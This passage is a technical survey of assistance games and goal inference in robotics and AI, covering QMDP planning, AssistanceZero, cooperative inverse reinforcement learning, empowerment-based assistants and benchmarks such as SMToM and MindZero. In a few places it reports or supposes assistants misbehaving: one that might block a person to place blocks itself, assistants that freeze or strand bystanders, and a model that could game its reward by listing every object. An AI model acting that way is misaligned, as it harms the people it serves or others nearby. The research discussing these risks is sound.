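The indicator $\mathbb{1}[g'=g]$ keeps the goal constant. This is a single-agent partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) whose hidden state is the goal. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) call it an assistance POMDP and credit the result to Rohin Shah and colleagues. A world model that takes both players' actions as input could supply the last term. The robot updates its belief $\mu$ about the goal by inverse planning.

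### What waiting is worth

The simplest way to plan with a belief is to work out the value of each action for every goal, as if the robot knew the goal, and then average:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{g} \mu(g)\, Q^{*}(s,a;g)$$

This method, called QMDP, requires solving only one ordinary planning problem per goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) explains that the method assumes the robot's uncertainty lasts for one step and then disappears.

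The corridor shows what this leaves out. With $\beta = 1$, the person has taken one step right, so the robot believes with probability 0.88 that they want B. The robot can go ahead and prepare the room at B. That is worth 1 if the person is heading there, but it costs 3 if they want A. Helping now is therefore worth

$$0.88 \times 1 - 0.12 \times 3 = 0.52$$

The robot can also wait for one more step, at a cost of 0.1, and then either help or do nothing. The person steps right again with probability 0.79. The belief in B then rises to 0.98, and helping is worth 0.93. If the person steps left, the belief falls back to 0.5. Helping would then be worth −1, so the robot does nothing and gets 0. Waiting is worth

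$$0.79 \times 0.93 + 0.21 \times 0 - 0.1 = 0.63$$

The whole benefit comes from the option to do nothing. A robot that would help after either step would get 0.52 minus the cost of the delay. If it could keep waiting after a step to the left, the value would be slightly above 0.63.

QMDP gives waiting a value of 0.78. It assumes that the robot will know the goal after the next step, so it counts 1 if the goal is B and 0 if it is A, then subtracts the 0.1 penalty for delay. The overestimate doesn't change the decision here, since waiting is the better choice anyway. If the penalty were 0.3, the true value of waiting would be 0.43, below the 0.52 from helping now, but QMDP would put it at 0.58 and the robot would wait.

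A larger problem appears when the robot can ask about the goal. Suppose asking reduces the reward by 0.15 and always gets a truthful answer. Asking is then worth 0.73, more than either other option. QMDP also assigns asking a value of 0.73, but it assigns waiting 0.78 because it assumes the robot will learn the goal without asking. A robot that plans this way will not give up reward to get information.

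An exact planner treats the belief as part of the state:

$$V(s,\mu) = \max_{a} \sum_{g} \mu(g) \sum_{b} \pi(b \mid s,g)\Big[ R(s,a,b;g) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\, V(s', \mu^{b}) \Big]$$

Here $\mu^{b}$ is the belief after the robot sees the person do $b$, so the plan includes a separate later decision for each possible observation. In the corridor the belief is a single number, but with a thousand goals it has 999 dimensions and exact planning is infeasible.

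The calculation also depends on how reliable the robot assumes the person is. With $\beta = 0.25$, the robot's belief in B is only 0.62 after the same step right, and helping now is worth −0.51. Even a second step right would not make helping worthwhile, so the robot would lose by observing one more step and should do nothing.

### A house with more than $10^{400}$ possible designs

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether a learned planner could handle a far larger set of goals. In their game, a simplified version of Minecraft, a person builds a house with help from an assistant that can't see the design. The world has 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Players can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, which gives more than 20,000 possible actions, although most are invalid at any moment. Both players gain a point for each correct placement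 or removal and lose a point for each incorrect one.

The goals are houses that people built for an earlier dataset, with separate sets for training and testing. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. Some kinds of help, such as digging out a foundation that the person has outlined, require little knowledge of the design, while others, such as adding decorations, require a lot.

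The researchers first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from rewards without planning. They tested it over 1,000 episodes with a simulated person who imitated human builders. Working alone, this person completed 70.8% of the house and placed or broke 200 blocks. An assistant trained with PPO and a recurrent network contributed nothing, and the best of many variants built 7.2% of the house.

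PPO had to learn both to predict the goal and to act on that prediction from the same noisy reward. Early in training, most blocks the assistant places are wrong, and the shared reward also varies with what the person does, so the easiest thing to learn is to build nothing. Adding a loss for predicting the goal wasn't enough to make PPO work well, and the best variant didn't use one. That variant rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous, since such an assistant may gain by stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

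AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, the game-playing system that searches through possible moves using known rules. Its recurrent network takes the history $H_t$ as input and has four heads. The policy head suggests the assistant's next action, the value head estimates the reward still to come, the goal head outputs a belief about the design, and the fourth predicts the person's next action.

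Before acting, the assistant simulates many possible futures from the current history. In each one it chooses an action for itself, favouring actions that have done well in earlier simulations, that the policy head recommends, or that it has rarely tried. It then samples an action for the person from the prediction head. The game's rules determine the next state, and both actions join the simulated history, $H'$. The reward is an average over goals:

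$$\hat R(H, a, b) = \sum_{g} \hat p(g \mid H')\, R(s,a,b;g)$$

When the search reaches a history it hasn't tried before, it uses the value head to estimate the remaining return and updates the values of the choices that led there. The resulting policy favours the actions the search tried most often.

The dependence on $H'$ addresses the problem in the corridor because, if the simulated person breaks a block, the goal head updates its estimate and the simulation continues with the new belief. Waiting to see what the person does can therefore be valuable in itself. Each sampled action also becomes evidence for the next prediction, so the simulated person doesn't keep changing goals, as the imagined cook could in the teammate-conditioned RSSM.

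No network can list $10^{400}$ possible houses, so the goal head gives a separate probability for each block type at each of the 1,100 locations. These separate probabilities can't directly express that two walls must match. The agent can still compute the average reward without that information, because the reward is a sum over blocks.

### Training with the true goals

Training reduces the average over time of five terms:

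$$
\begin{aligned}
&\lambda_1\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi^{\text{search}}_t \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid H_t)\big] \;+\; \lambda_2\, \big(\hat V(H_t) - G_t\big)^2 \;-\; \lambda_3 \ln \hat p(g \mid H_t) \\
&\quad +\; \lambda_4\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\hat p(\cdot \mid H_t) \,\|\, \hat p_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid H_t)\big] \;-\; \lambda_5 \ln \hat p(b_t \mid H_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first term moves the policy head towards the search's choices. The second trains the value head on $G_t$, the discounted reward that followed. The third and fifth are log losses on the goal and the person's action. The fourth keeps the goal head close to the predictions it made when the data came in, because otherwise it overfits to the most recent houses.

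The third term contains the true goal $g$, and so does the reward behind $G_t$. AssistanceZero's training therefore used the true goal for every house, which was unavailable only at test time. In a real kitchen, these goal labels would have to cover everything the reward depends on.

With the same simulated person as before, the assistant built 27% of the house. The person took 158 actions instead of 200, and the pair completed 79.8% of the design. Switching off the search at test time made no difference, so the policy head had already learned what the search found during training. The assistant needed memory, since a version without a recurrent network contributed nothing.

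### Which simulated person to train with

An assistant trained with a poor model of people may fail with real ones. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of people. Two were trained with reinforcement learning to build the house well. One of these used PPO with a bonus for randomness, which approximates Boltzmann rationality. Three imitated recordings of five people, who built 18 houses between them, half alone and half with a human assistant. The last three used piKL, which searches for rewarding actions but stays close to an imitation model.

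The table gives each model's cross-entropy on real people's actions, where lower is better, and the share of a house it completed alone in ten minutes.

| Model of the person | Cross-entropy, person alone | Cross-entropy, person with assistant | House completed in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% |
| Imitation, alone data | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% |
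| Imitation, assisted data | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% |
| Imitation, all data | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% |
| piKL, alone data | 2.18 | 2.37 | 66% |
| piKL, assisted data | 2.25 | 2.29 | 74% |
| piKL, all data | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% |
| Real people | – | – | 80% |

The reward-based models built too fast and predicted people badly. Pure imitation predicted individual actions best but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated. The piKL models came close to people on both measures. The researchers then trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all eight. The piKL models produced the best assistants, and the two reward-based models produced the worst. This comparison directly tests the noisy-rationality assumption behind much of inverse planning, and the assumption performed poorly, at least in the form that PPO learned.

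The researchers then used the piKL model trained on all the data to compare ways of building an assistant. AssistanceZero built 26% of the house. One alternative, which learned to predict builders' actions without seeing the design, much as a code-completion tool does, built 2.3%. A second started from that network and was trained further to imitate an expert human assistant. It built 2.9%, but it had little to imitate because the recordings of expert assistance covered only nine houses.

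Sixteen people then tried the assistants. After a practice round, each built the same house four times: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human player. The order varied, and the researchers didn't tell participants which assistant they had. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, AssistanceZero averaged 3.1, the imitation baseline 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove others like them.

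The study shows that an assistant trained with simulated people can help real people it has not encountered before. But the researchers assigned each participant a house and showed it as a transparent blueprint. No participant changed the design partway through or had only a vague idea of it, and the assistant already knew how any design would translate into points.

### When the person acts to inform

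So far the model of the person has been fixed, but people behave differently when they know that a helper is watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person and a robot making paperclips and staples. Only the person knows how much they value a paperclip relative to a staple. The person first makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

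Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to a person and a staple 0.48. Acting alone, the person would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that sees this and assumes the person is acting alone concludes that they prefer paperclips and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, their own output is worth 0.04 less, but the robot infers that they value both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The less efficient action produces more value in total because it informs the robot about the person's preferences.

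Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best pair of policies can be found by solving a single-agent problem. In that problem, one imaginary planner chooses the robot's action and a rule that gives the person's action for every goal. The robot's policy then depends only on the current state and its belief about the goal. But the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of goals. With five actions and 20 goals, there are $5^{20}$ rules, or about 95 trillion. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this exponential growth. Because the person has full information, their method can find the best action for each goal separately. In their solutions to larger problems, the simulated people also taught the robot.

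Lazarski and Fernández Fisac studied cases in which one round of such reasoning is enough. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two Tetris shapes, starting from two stacked blocks. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person places one block, and then the robot places the other.

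Suppose the robot starts with a belief of 0.2 in the wide shape, and the person puts a block at the side. Someone who wants the wide shape would always do this, while someone who wants the tall shape would do it half the time. The belief in the wide shape therefore rises only to

$$\frac{2 \times 0.2}{1 + 0.2} = 0.33$$

This is the maximum, however reliable the person is assumed to be. The robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person had started on top instead, the wide shape would have been impossible. Whenever the initial belief is below one third, a person who wants the wide shape cannot get it.

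The robot can solve this problem by imagining a person who anticipates its response. Someone who wants the tall shape does slightly better by starting on top, which rules out the wide shape. The robot can then infer that a block at the side means the wide shape, so it can be certain of the goal after one move in either case. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies if every goal has its own signal and the signals carry no penalty. Computing the policies takes time proportional to the product of the number of goals and the numbers of actions available to the two players.

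The proof assumes perfectly reliable players, and the supporting test was a calculation in this same block game. With real people, the accuracy of the robot that expects signals depends largely on whether they signal. If 20% want the wide shape and everyone acts as though alone, the simpler robot always builds the tall shape and is right 80% of the time. The robot that expects signals is right only 60% of the time, because half of those who want the tall shape start at the side. If everyone signals, the robot that expects signals is always right. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this robot is still preferable because it responds more to what people do, which gives them more control over the outcome. This is true only for people who have learned the signals.

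### Learning to cooperate from scratch

Such signals could also develop through practice. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a person and an assistant who meet for $T$ rounds. In each round the person has a new preference and acts, and the assistant sees the action and responds. Both then see the reward. The measure of success is regret, which compares their total with that of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight:

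$$\alpha \max_{\pi_{\text{person}},\, \pi_{\text{robot}}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi_{\text{person}}, \pi_{\text{robot}}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

The factor $\alpha$ relaxes the comparison to a fraction of the best total, and the paper gives efficient algorithms for $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, or about 63%. Over $T$ rounds, regret grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ if the two learn separately, and as $T^{1/2}$ if they agree on a code beforehand. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds without the code and four times as many with it.

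An assistant's policy is a list with one response for each action by the person, and the person picks the entry that is most useful for their preference. A new entry adds less to a list that already has good ones. The algorithms rely on these diminishing returns, called submodularity, to find a reasonably good list without checking every possibility. The person's algorithm also has to change its policy rarely, and the assistant's has to adapt quickly when that policy changes.

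No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% with regret that grows more slowly than $T$, unless RP = NP. Whether RP = NP is still an open question. If it were true, fast randomised algorithms would exist for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. So learning to cooperate optimally can be computationally hard even with perfectly shared interests.

The setting differs greatly from a kitchen because the person has to follow the prescribed algorithm, the sequence of preferences can't depend on what the assistant does, and the assistant sees the reward after each round. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open the case of a long interaction with one fixed goal, which is the usual situation for a household robot.

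### Partners with interests of their own

An assistance game no longer fits if the robot works for one flatmate while another wants the same burner. The second flatmate has a different reward from the robot's and may make choices based on what they expect the robot to do.

An interactive POMDP extends the robot's belief to include a model of the flatmate as well as the state of the kitchen. This model consists of the flatmate's goal, their own beliefs and how they make decisions. Those beliefs may in turn include a model of the robot. Jha and colleagues' game with Alice and Bob is a small example of such nesting. After the flatmate acts, the robot updates each candidate model. It solves the flatmate's planning problem to see how likely the action was, works out what the flatmate would have learned from the latest events, and adjusts the model's weight. In practice the nesting has to stop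 at some level, because ten candidate models at each of three levels already make 1,000 combinations.

In an inverse game, the observer learns all the players' objectives from their joint behaviour. For each combination of goals it finds an equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player would gain by deviating alone, and asks how probable the observed actions are:

$$P(g_1, g_2 \mid \text{actions}) \;\propto\; P(g_1, g_2) \prod_{t} \pi_1(b^1_t \mid s_t; g_1, g_2)\; \pi_2(b^2_t \mid s_t; g_1, g_2)$$

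An inverse game is inverse planning with a game solver in place of the planner. Suppose two people meet in a corridor and one steps towards the wall. An observer who considers that person alone might infer that they want to be near the wall. An observer who uses an inverse game can instead explain the step as making room for the other person. But a game may have several equilibria, such as either person giving way, and the inferred goals can depend on which one the observer assumes.

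A common way to avoid this complexity is to return to a fixed model of the partner. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does this for an AI coach that helps people learn to fly racing drones. The learner wants good laps now, while the coach is rewarded for how well the learner would fly without help. The learner's skill is hidden. The researchers modelled learners as Boltzmann-rational, with $\beta$ rising with skill, and added probabilities that skill improves or declines after each success or failure. Building the learner's behaviour into the simulator turns the game into a single-agent POMDP.

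The coach mixes an expert's commands with the learner's and decides how much of each to use. In a study with 33 people, 40 minutes of coaching cut lap times by 27.9% on average, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% for two other coaching methods. Planning around someone with different interests therefore doesn't always require nested reasoning. The coach could do without it because the learner had no reason to mislead the coach about their skill, whereas the flatmate might well reach for the burner early to claim it.

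### Helping by preserving options

If the robot expects to learn the goal later, it can concentrate on not spoiling anything in the meantime. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies an assistance game in which the robot learns nothing about the goal until time $T$ and then learns it completely. Its best policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t<T} \gamma^{t} \sum_{g} P(g)\, R(s_t; g) \;+\; \gamma^{T} \sum_{g} P(g)\, V^{*}(s_T; g)\Big]$$

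The first part is the expected reward before the goal is known. The second is higher for states from which the robot can still do well for many goals. QMDP goes wrong by using this same average, but here the average is exact because the goal does become known. In the kitchen, the second part gives the robot a reason to leave the colander in the sink.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, go further and drop the list of goals. Their assistant increases the person's empowerment, a measure of how much the person's actions affect what happens later:

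$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, I(b_t;\, s^{+} \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $s^{+}$ is a randomly chosen future state, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much the person's action reveals about that state. If someone in the corridor is equally likely to go left or right, and each choice leads to a different room, the mutual information is 0.69 nats. If both doors are locked and the person ends up in the same place either way, it is zero. An assistant that doesn't know which room the person wants can therefore help by unlocking both doors.

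The method estimates this quantity by learning two predictors of future states, one that takes the person's action as input and one that doesn't. The assistant's reward is the difference between the two predictors' scores for the future that followed, so it is high when knowing the person's action made that future easier to predict. This requires the kind of predictive knowledge found in a world model, but no assumption about what the person wants.

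Myers and colleagues also prove that, for a Boltzmann-rational person and a sufficiently long horizon, the person's average reward is at least $(e/\beta)\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$, so higher empowerment guarantees a higher minimum. The proof assumes that the person can reach every state and that their possible rewards are spread evenly over all states. But people's preferences aren't spread so evenly. Few cooks want the pot to boil dry, so preserving their ability to make that happen does little to help them.

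In the experiments, the assistant moved obstacles for a simulated person in a small grid and passed ingredients to a simulated cook in Overcooked. An earlier empowerment method did as well as the new one with two obstacles, but worse than a randomly acting assistant with more. The new method scored highest in all three Overcooked layouts. In the cramped room it scored 91, compared with 69 for a random assistant and 39 for one that inferred the cook's reward. The score of 39 shows how badly goal inference can go wrong, but outscoring a baseline that does worse than chance is weak evidence for the new method. None of the tests compared empowerment with a planner like AssistanceZero or involved real people.

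More recently, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applied the idea to language models, training a coding assistant on existing text without human feedback. Simulated programmers solved difficult problems almost three times as often with it as with a conventionally fine-tuned assistant.

The main objection is that people often want to give up options. Myers and colleagues themselves give the example of a family whose choice of holidays narrows when they decide to have a child, which is no reason for an assistant to discourage them. Similarly, a robot designed only to preserve options might try to stop someone from cooking their last packet of pasta. Their measure also depends on how varied the person's behaviour is. Someone who steps right 88% of the time can have at most 0.37 nats of empowerment per step, however many doors are open, so an assistant could score better with an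 indecisive person than with a determined one.

An assistant that helps one person may also reduce other people's control. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in 400 small grids with walls and movable boxes. It counted the bystander as disempowered if they had less control over future states than they would with an assistant that acted at random. When the assistant maximised the user's empowerment, the bystander was disempowered in 27% to 56% of grids, depending on what the assistant could do. When the assistant inferred the user's goal and helped with that, the bystander was disempowered in 49% to 96% of grids.

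Goal-inferring assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps had the highest rate. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. In other grids, assistants caused harm by doing nothing. For example, one left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them would never benefit the user.

Preserving options was therefore less harmful to bystanders than pursuing an inferred goal, though still far from harmless. The researchers also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 grids where the user-only version had disempowered the bystander, this assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user's reward fell significantly. The researchers chose to weight both people equally, and they acknowledge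 that there is no ground truth about whom an assistant should put first.

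## How accurately do these models recover goals that are known?

Scoring a guess about someone's goal requires knowing the goal, and recordings of ordinary behaviour don't label it. Researchers therefore measure accuracy in settings where they choose the goal. They can program it into a simulated actor or assign it to a person, as in AssistanceZero's human study, where participants built from a blueprint. Some methods also need data with known goals before they can infer anything. For example, *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) fits its Bayesian model of a user to 1,968 cursor movements with known targets.

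Both kinds of setting are somewhat unrealistic. A simulated actor follows a rule that researchers wrote, and the model under test may assume the same rule. A person with an assigned goal acts freely, but knows exactly what they want from the start and has little reason to change their mind.

### Four different tests

A model can pass one test of goal inference and fail another. As the pasta and soup example showed, a robot can predict the cook's next action without knowing the dish. A second test is whether it can identify the dish before the spaghetti comes out. Its confidence should also match its accuracy, so if it is right seven times in ten, it should give its guesses a probability of about 0.7. Finally, a designer can switch the robot's inferred goal from pasta to soup and check whether its predictions change as the cook's behaviour would.

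Many studies report task success rather than how accurately a model recovers known goals. In *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, Jiang and Wang (2026) audited 113 works related to predicting how other people or agents will respond, and could classify the main evaluation in 106. Task success was the main measure in 40, including MetaMind, which reports StarCraft win rates. Another 32 tested predictions on recorded actions, and 25 tested inferences about what someone currently thinks or feels. Only 9 measured how a real person responded to an action that the system or the experimenter had chosen. One author classified most of the works, so the exact counts are less reliable than the overall pattern.

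Task success is a poor measure of how accurately an assistant infers a goal, because the assistant can help without knowing the goal or get in the way despite knowing it.

Even a direct score for naming goals depends on how much behaviour the model is given. *Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Intention Anticipation in Human Behavior* (2026) infers the overall purpose of a sequence of everyday actions, such as a morning routine. The model's top prediction was right 67.2% of the time after a quarter of the sequence and 81.4% after three quarters. At the quarter mark, a simple classifier given only the names of the actions so far came within half a percentage point of the model's accuracy, so the extra detail in the recordings had added almost nothing by then.

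### How confident should the model be?

A belief is calibrated, in the definition given by *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), if events with an assigned probability of $p$ happen in about that proportion of cases. If a robot assigns pasta a probability of 0.7 on a hundred evenings, the cook should make pasta on about 70 of them. Two common scores reward good probabilities. With $\mu_t(g)$ for the probability of goal $g$ in case $t$, and $g^*_t$ for the true goal, they are

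$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{g}\big(\mu_t(g) - \mathbb{1}[g = g^*_t]\big)^2, \qquad \text{Log} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln \mu_t(g^*_t)$$

Lower is better for both, and on average both are lowest when the model reports the true probabilities.

The corridor example shows what these scores add to accuracy. Suppose all the walkers are the less reliable kind, with $\beta = 0.25$. Among those whose first two steps are to the right, 73% want B. A robot that assumes the correct $\beta$ gives B a probability of 0.73, while one that assumes $\beta = 1$ gives it 0.98. Both predict B, so both are right 73% of the time.

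| Probability given to B | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| 0.98 | 0.52 | 1.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The overconfident robot scores worse than one that gives both goals equal probability. It would also act worse. With the earlier payoffs for preparing the room at B (a gain of 1 or a loss of 3), it expects to gain 0.93 by helping, but helping actually loses 0.08 on average.

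A model can score well on average and still be overconfident at the moments when it matters. *WoRD* (2026), a method for recognising goals from partial movements, includes a separate measure of whether a belief settles on one goal too early. On a roundabout, drivers heading for different exits share the same arc, so a good belief should stay divided between the exits for most of the drive. A recurrent network trained with cross-entropy had a competitive Brier score but tended to settle too early. A network that fits its training cases too closely can be overconfident about new ones.

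### Walkers with 24 possible destinations

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) tested goal naming and editing in a simulator. Its framework, SMToM, trains a network to infer what an actor wants and what it believes, then predict its goal from both.

The simulated map has 24 destinations, four in each of six categories such as getting food, studying and exercising. Each walker has fixed preferences and also holds beliefs about which places are open. Every place is open, but in most walks the walker wrongly believes that three to five are closed. The simulator draws a category according to the walker's preferences, then a destination in that category that the walker believes is open. The walker takes a route close to the shortest one.

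The network has three encoders. One reads ten earlier trips by the same walker, another reads five recent trips, and a third reads the current path so far. From the earlier and recent trips, the network estimates the walker's preferences $\hat w$, with one probability per destination, and its beliefs $\hat o$, the probability that the walker thinks each place is open. A walker who usually visits a café but has lately stayed away may believe that it has closed. The final stage then predicts the destination:

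$$\hat p(g) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(f(\hat w,\, \hat o,\, z)\big)$$

where $z$ summarises the current path and $f$ is a small network. Doering and colleagues call this design a bottleneck, because the final stage can use the earlier trips only through $\hat w$ and $\hat o$. A designer can therefore change an entry in either one and rerun the final stage to see what follows.

Training uses the simulator's true values for all three quantities:

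$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \hat p(g^*) + \mathrm{KL}[\,w \,\|\, \hat w\,] + 5\,\mathrm{CE}(o, \hat o)$$

The last term is the cross-entropy error on beliefs, with extra weight on places the walker thinks are closed. The training set has 2,040 walks by 15 walkers. At test time, the network gets only the paths.

The main comparison is with an informed Bayesian planner, which takes its prior from the walker's earlier destinations and uses the Boltzmann formula to score how well each step fits each goal. The planner therefore starts with a nearly correct model of how the walkers move, whereas the network has to learn one. The table shows how often each method's top guess was right after half the path. Random guessing would be right 4% of the time. The last column shows results for a version of the network with the same training labels but no bottleneck.

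| Test walks | SMToM | Bayesian planner | No bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same walkers and kinds of belief as in training | 36.3% | 34.8% | 31.5% |
| New walkers | 36.1% | 40.4% | 27.5% |
| New combinations of beliefs | 34.4% | 34.0% | 28.5% |
| New walkers and new combinations | 38.0% | 39.8% | 28.8% |

The 1.5-point lead over the planner in the first row amounts to about seven walks out of 480, and the planner was ahead for new walkers. More usefully, SMToM was as accurate with new walkers as with familiar ones, so it hadn't just memorised the original 15. However, the new walkers chose destinations and routes by the same rules as the others.

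Given the full path, the planner identified the goal 93.1% of the time and SMToM only 55.6%. The full path ends at the goal, so the input already contains the answer. But SMToM averages its encoding over every point on the path, which dilutes the last one, and its accuracy fell slightly between 90% of the path and the end. The 55.6% therefore reflects a weakness in how SMToM processes paths more than the difficulty of inferring the goal.

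The advantage of the bottleneck is also uncertain. In a rerun with five random seeds, SMToM was right 19.6% of the time and the version without the bottleneck 25.3%. Doering and colleagues accept that the bottleneck doesn't reliably improve accuracy, but argue that it is valuable because it lets people edit what the model has inferred. They leave checks of calibration on unfamiliar data to future work.

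### False beliefs are harder to detect than desires

Earlier destinations are fairly direct evidence of what a walker wants, but a false belief shows up mainly as a place the walker doesn't visit. SMToM classified 76.1% of all belief entries correctly. Answering "open" every time would have done better, because walkers believe that about 86% of places are open.

The F1 score for places that the walker believes are closed is more informative. It combines the share of the network's "closed" answers that are right with the share of places believed closed that the network finds. SMToM scored 33.3%, compared with about 24% for always answering "closed" and zero for always answering "open", so the network had learned only a little.

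Doering and colleagues suspected that the network had seen too few examples of false beliefs. When they made false beliefs more common, its F1 score on test walks rose from 39% to 52%. They take this as evidence that the problem was mostly a shortage of examples. But F1 rises automatically when closed places are more common. The score for always answering "closed" would have risen from 24% to 46%, so the network's lead over that rule shrank.

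Beliefs also contributed little to the goal predictions. Removing SMToM's belief channel had little effect on how often it predicted the correct destination, while removing the desire channel lowered accuracy substantially. False beliefs rarely change the destination in this simulator, so goal accuracy doesn't show whether a model can account for them.

### Editing an inferred desire or belief

To test the channels more directly, Doering and colleagues gave the network half a path, then edited only one channel. When they replaced a walker's inferred preferences with an equal preference for the four places in another category, the predicted probability that the walker would go to one of those places rose by about 34 percentage points on average.

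Editing beliefs had much less effect. Walkers in the simulator never head for a place they believe is closed, so marking the true destination as closed should have reduced its probability to zero. The probability fell by only 1.5 points for familiar walkers and 2.4 for new ones, and the fall for familiar walkers was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance once the analysis allowed for repeated walks by the same walker.

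To test whether the network's new predictions were correct, and not just shifted in the right direction, the researchers gave the simulated walker the same new desire or belief, let the simulator choose a destination again, and compared that destination with the network's prediction. The network's top prediction matched in 6% to 22% of cases, depending on the edit and the type of data. Its top five predictions included the right destination in 33% to 47% of cases, compared with 21% for five random guesses.

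Even a perfect model would often be wrong, since the simulator's choice is partly random. But after a change of desire, the new destination is always one of the four places in the new category, so picking one of them at random would be right 25% of the time, more often than the network was. One reason may be that the network's input still included half a walk towards the old destination, which conflicted with the edit.

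In another check, the simulator generated a fresh walk to the new destination, and the network read the first half without any edits. Its top guess was right in 10% to 18% of cases. Its record of earlier trips still reflected the walker's old desires and beliefs, so it may have given too much weight to habit. A kitchen robot that made this error would keep predicting pasta for someone who had just stopped liking it.

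### Rewarding goals that explain the actions

SMToM needs true desires and beliefs as training labels, which a recording of a real person can't provide. *MindZero* trains a language model without such labels. The model receives a record of what a person has done so far and outputs a short list of possible goals $g_i$, each with a probability $q_i$. A separate evaluator estimates how likely the person's actions would be under each goal. In a grid world the evaluator is a planner, and in a simulated household it is a much larger language model. The training reward is

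$$R = \sum_{i} q_i \ln\big(P(b_{1:t} \mid g_i, s_{1:t})\,P(g_i)\big) \;-\; \sum_{i} q_i \ln q_i$$

The first sum is high when the listed goals are plausible and explain the actions. The second part is an entropy bonus, which is larger when the model spreads its probability over several goals. To see how they work together, write $u_i$ for the product inside the first logarithm and $U$ for the total of all the $u_i$. The reward is then

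$$R = \ln U - \mathrm{KL}\big[\,q \,\|\, u/U\,\big]$$

For a given list, this is highest when $q_i = u_i/U$, which is Bayes' rule applied to the goals on the list.

Suppose the cook has only filled a large pot, which fits pasta and soup equally well, and the priors are 0.7 for pasta and 0.3 for soup. With the entropy bonus, the best answer is to repeat those priors, whereas without it the best answer is to give pasta a probability of 1. The bonus therefore makes calibrated probabilities the best answer, although they can only be as good as the evaluator's estimates.

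The main test measures speedup, which is the time a person needs alone divided by the time they need with help, minus 1. In the grid world, a simulated person wants to put two of eight objects next to each other. In the household, a simulated person gathers objects for a chore such as setting the table. The table compares two large commercial models from late 2025 with versions of Qwen3, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, before and after MindZero training.

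| Model inferring the goal | Speedup, grid world | Speedup, household |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, untrained | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3 with MindZero training | 23.0% | 19.1% |

The large models failed in the grid world because their guesses kept changing, so the helper repeatedly changed direction and never picked anything up. That comparison wasn't quite fair, because only the trained model's instructions explained that the person always goes to the nearer object first. In the household test, Gemini 3 Flash did almost as well as the trained model, with no special training. That test had only 16 episodes, and one of its two apartments had appeared in training.

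Multiple-choice questions measured goal inference more directly. In the grid world, where each question had two options, the trained model answered 95% correctly, compared with 83.7% for Gemini 3 Pro. Before training, the model scored 37.7%, below the 50% expected from guessing. On 600 household questions about a person's goals and beliefs, the best MindZero model answered 77.8% correctly. AutoToM, a method that reasons explicitly about goals and actions for each question, scored 80.2% with Gemini 3 Flash. With a small Qwen3 model, AutoToM scored 54.7%, while MindZero raised the same model to 72.7%.

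In the household test, removing the entropy bonus reduced the speedup from 19.1% to 5.2%. Limiting the model to one goal instead reduced it to 10.3%, which fits the earlier argument for planning with a full belief. Removing the prior lowered the speedup only to 17.0%. The prior discourages the model from gaming the reward by listing every object in the apartment as part of the goal, which would make almost anything the person picks up fit.

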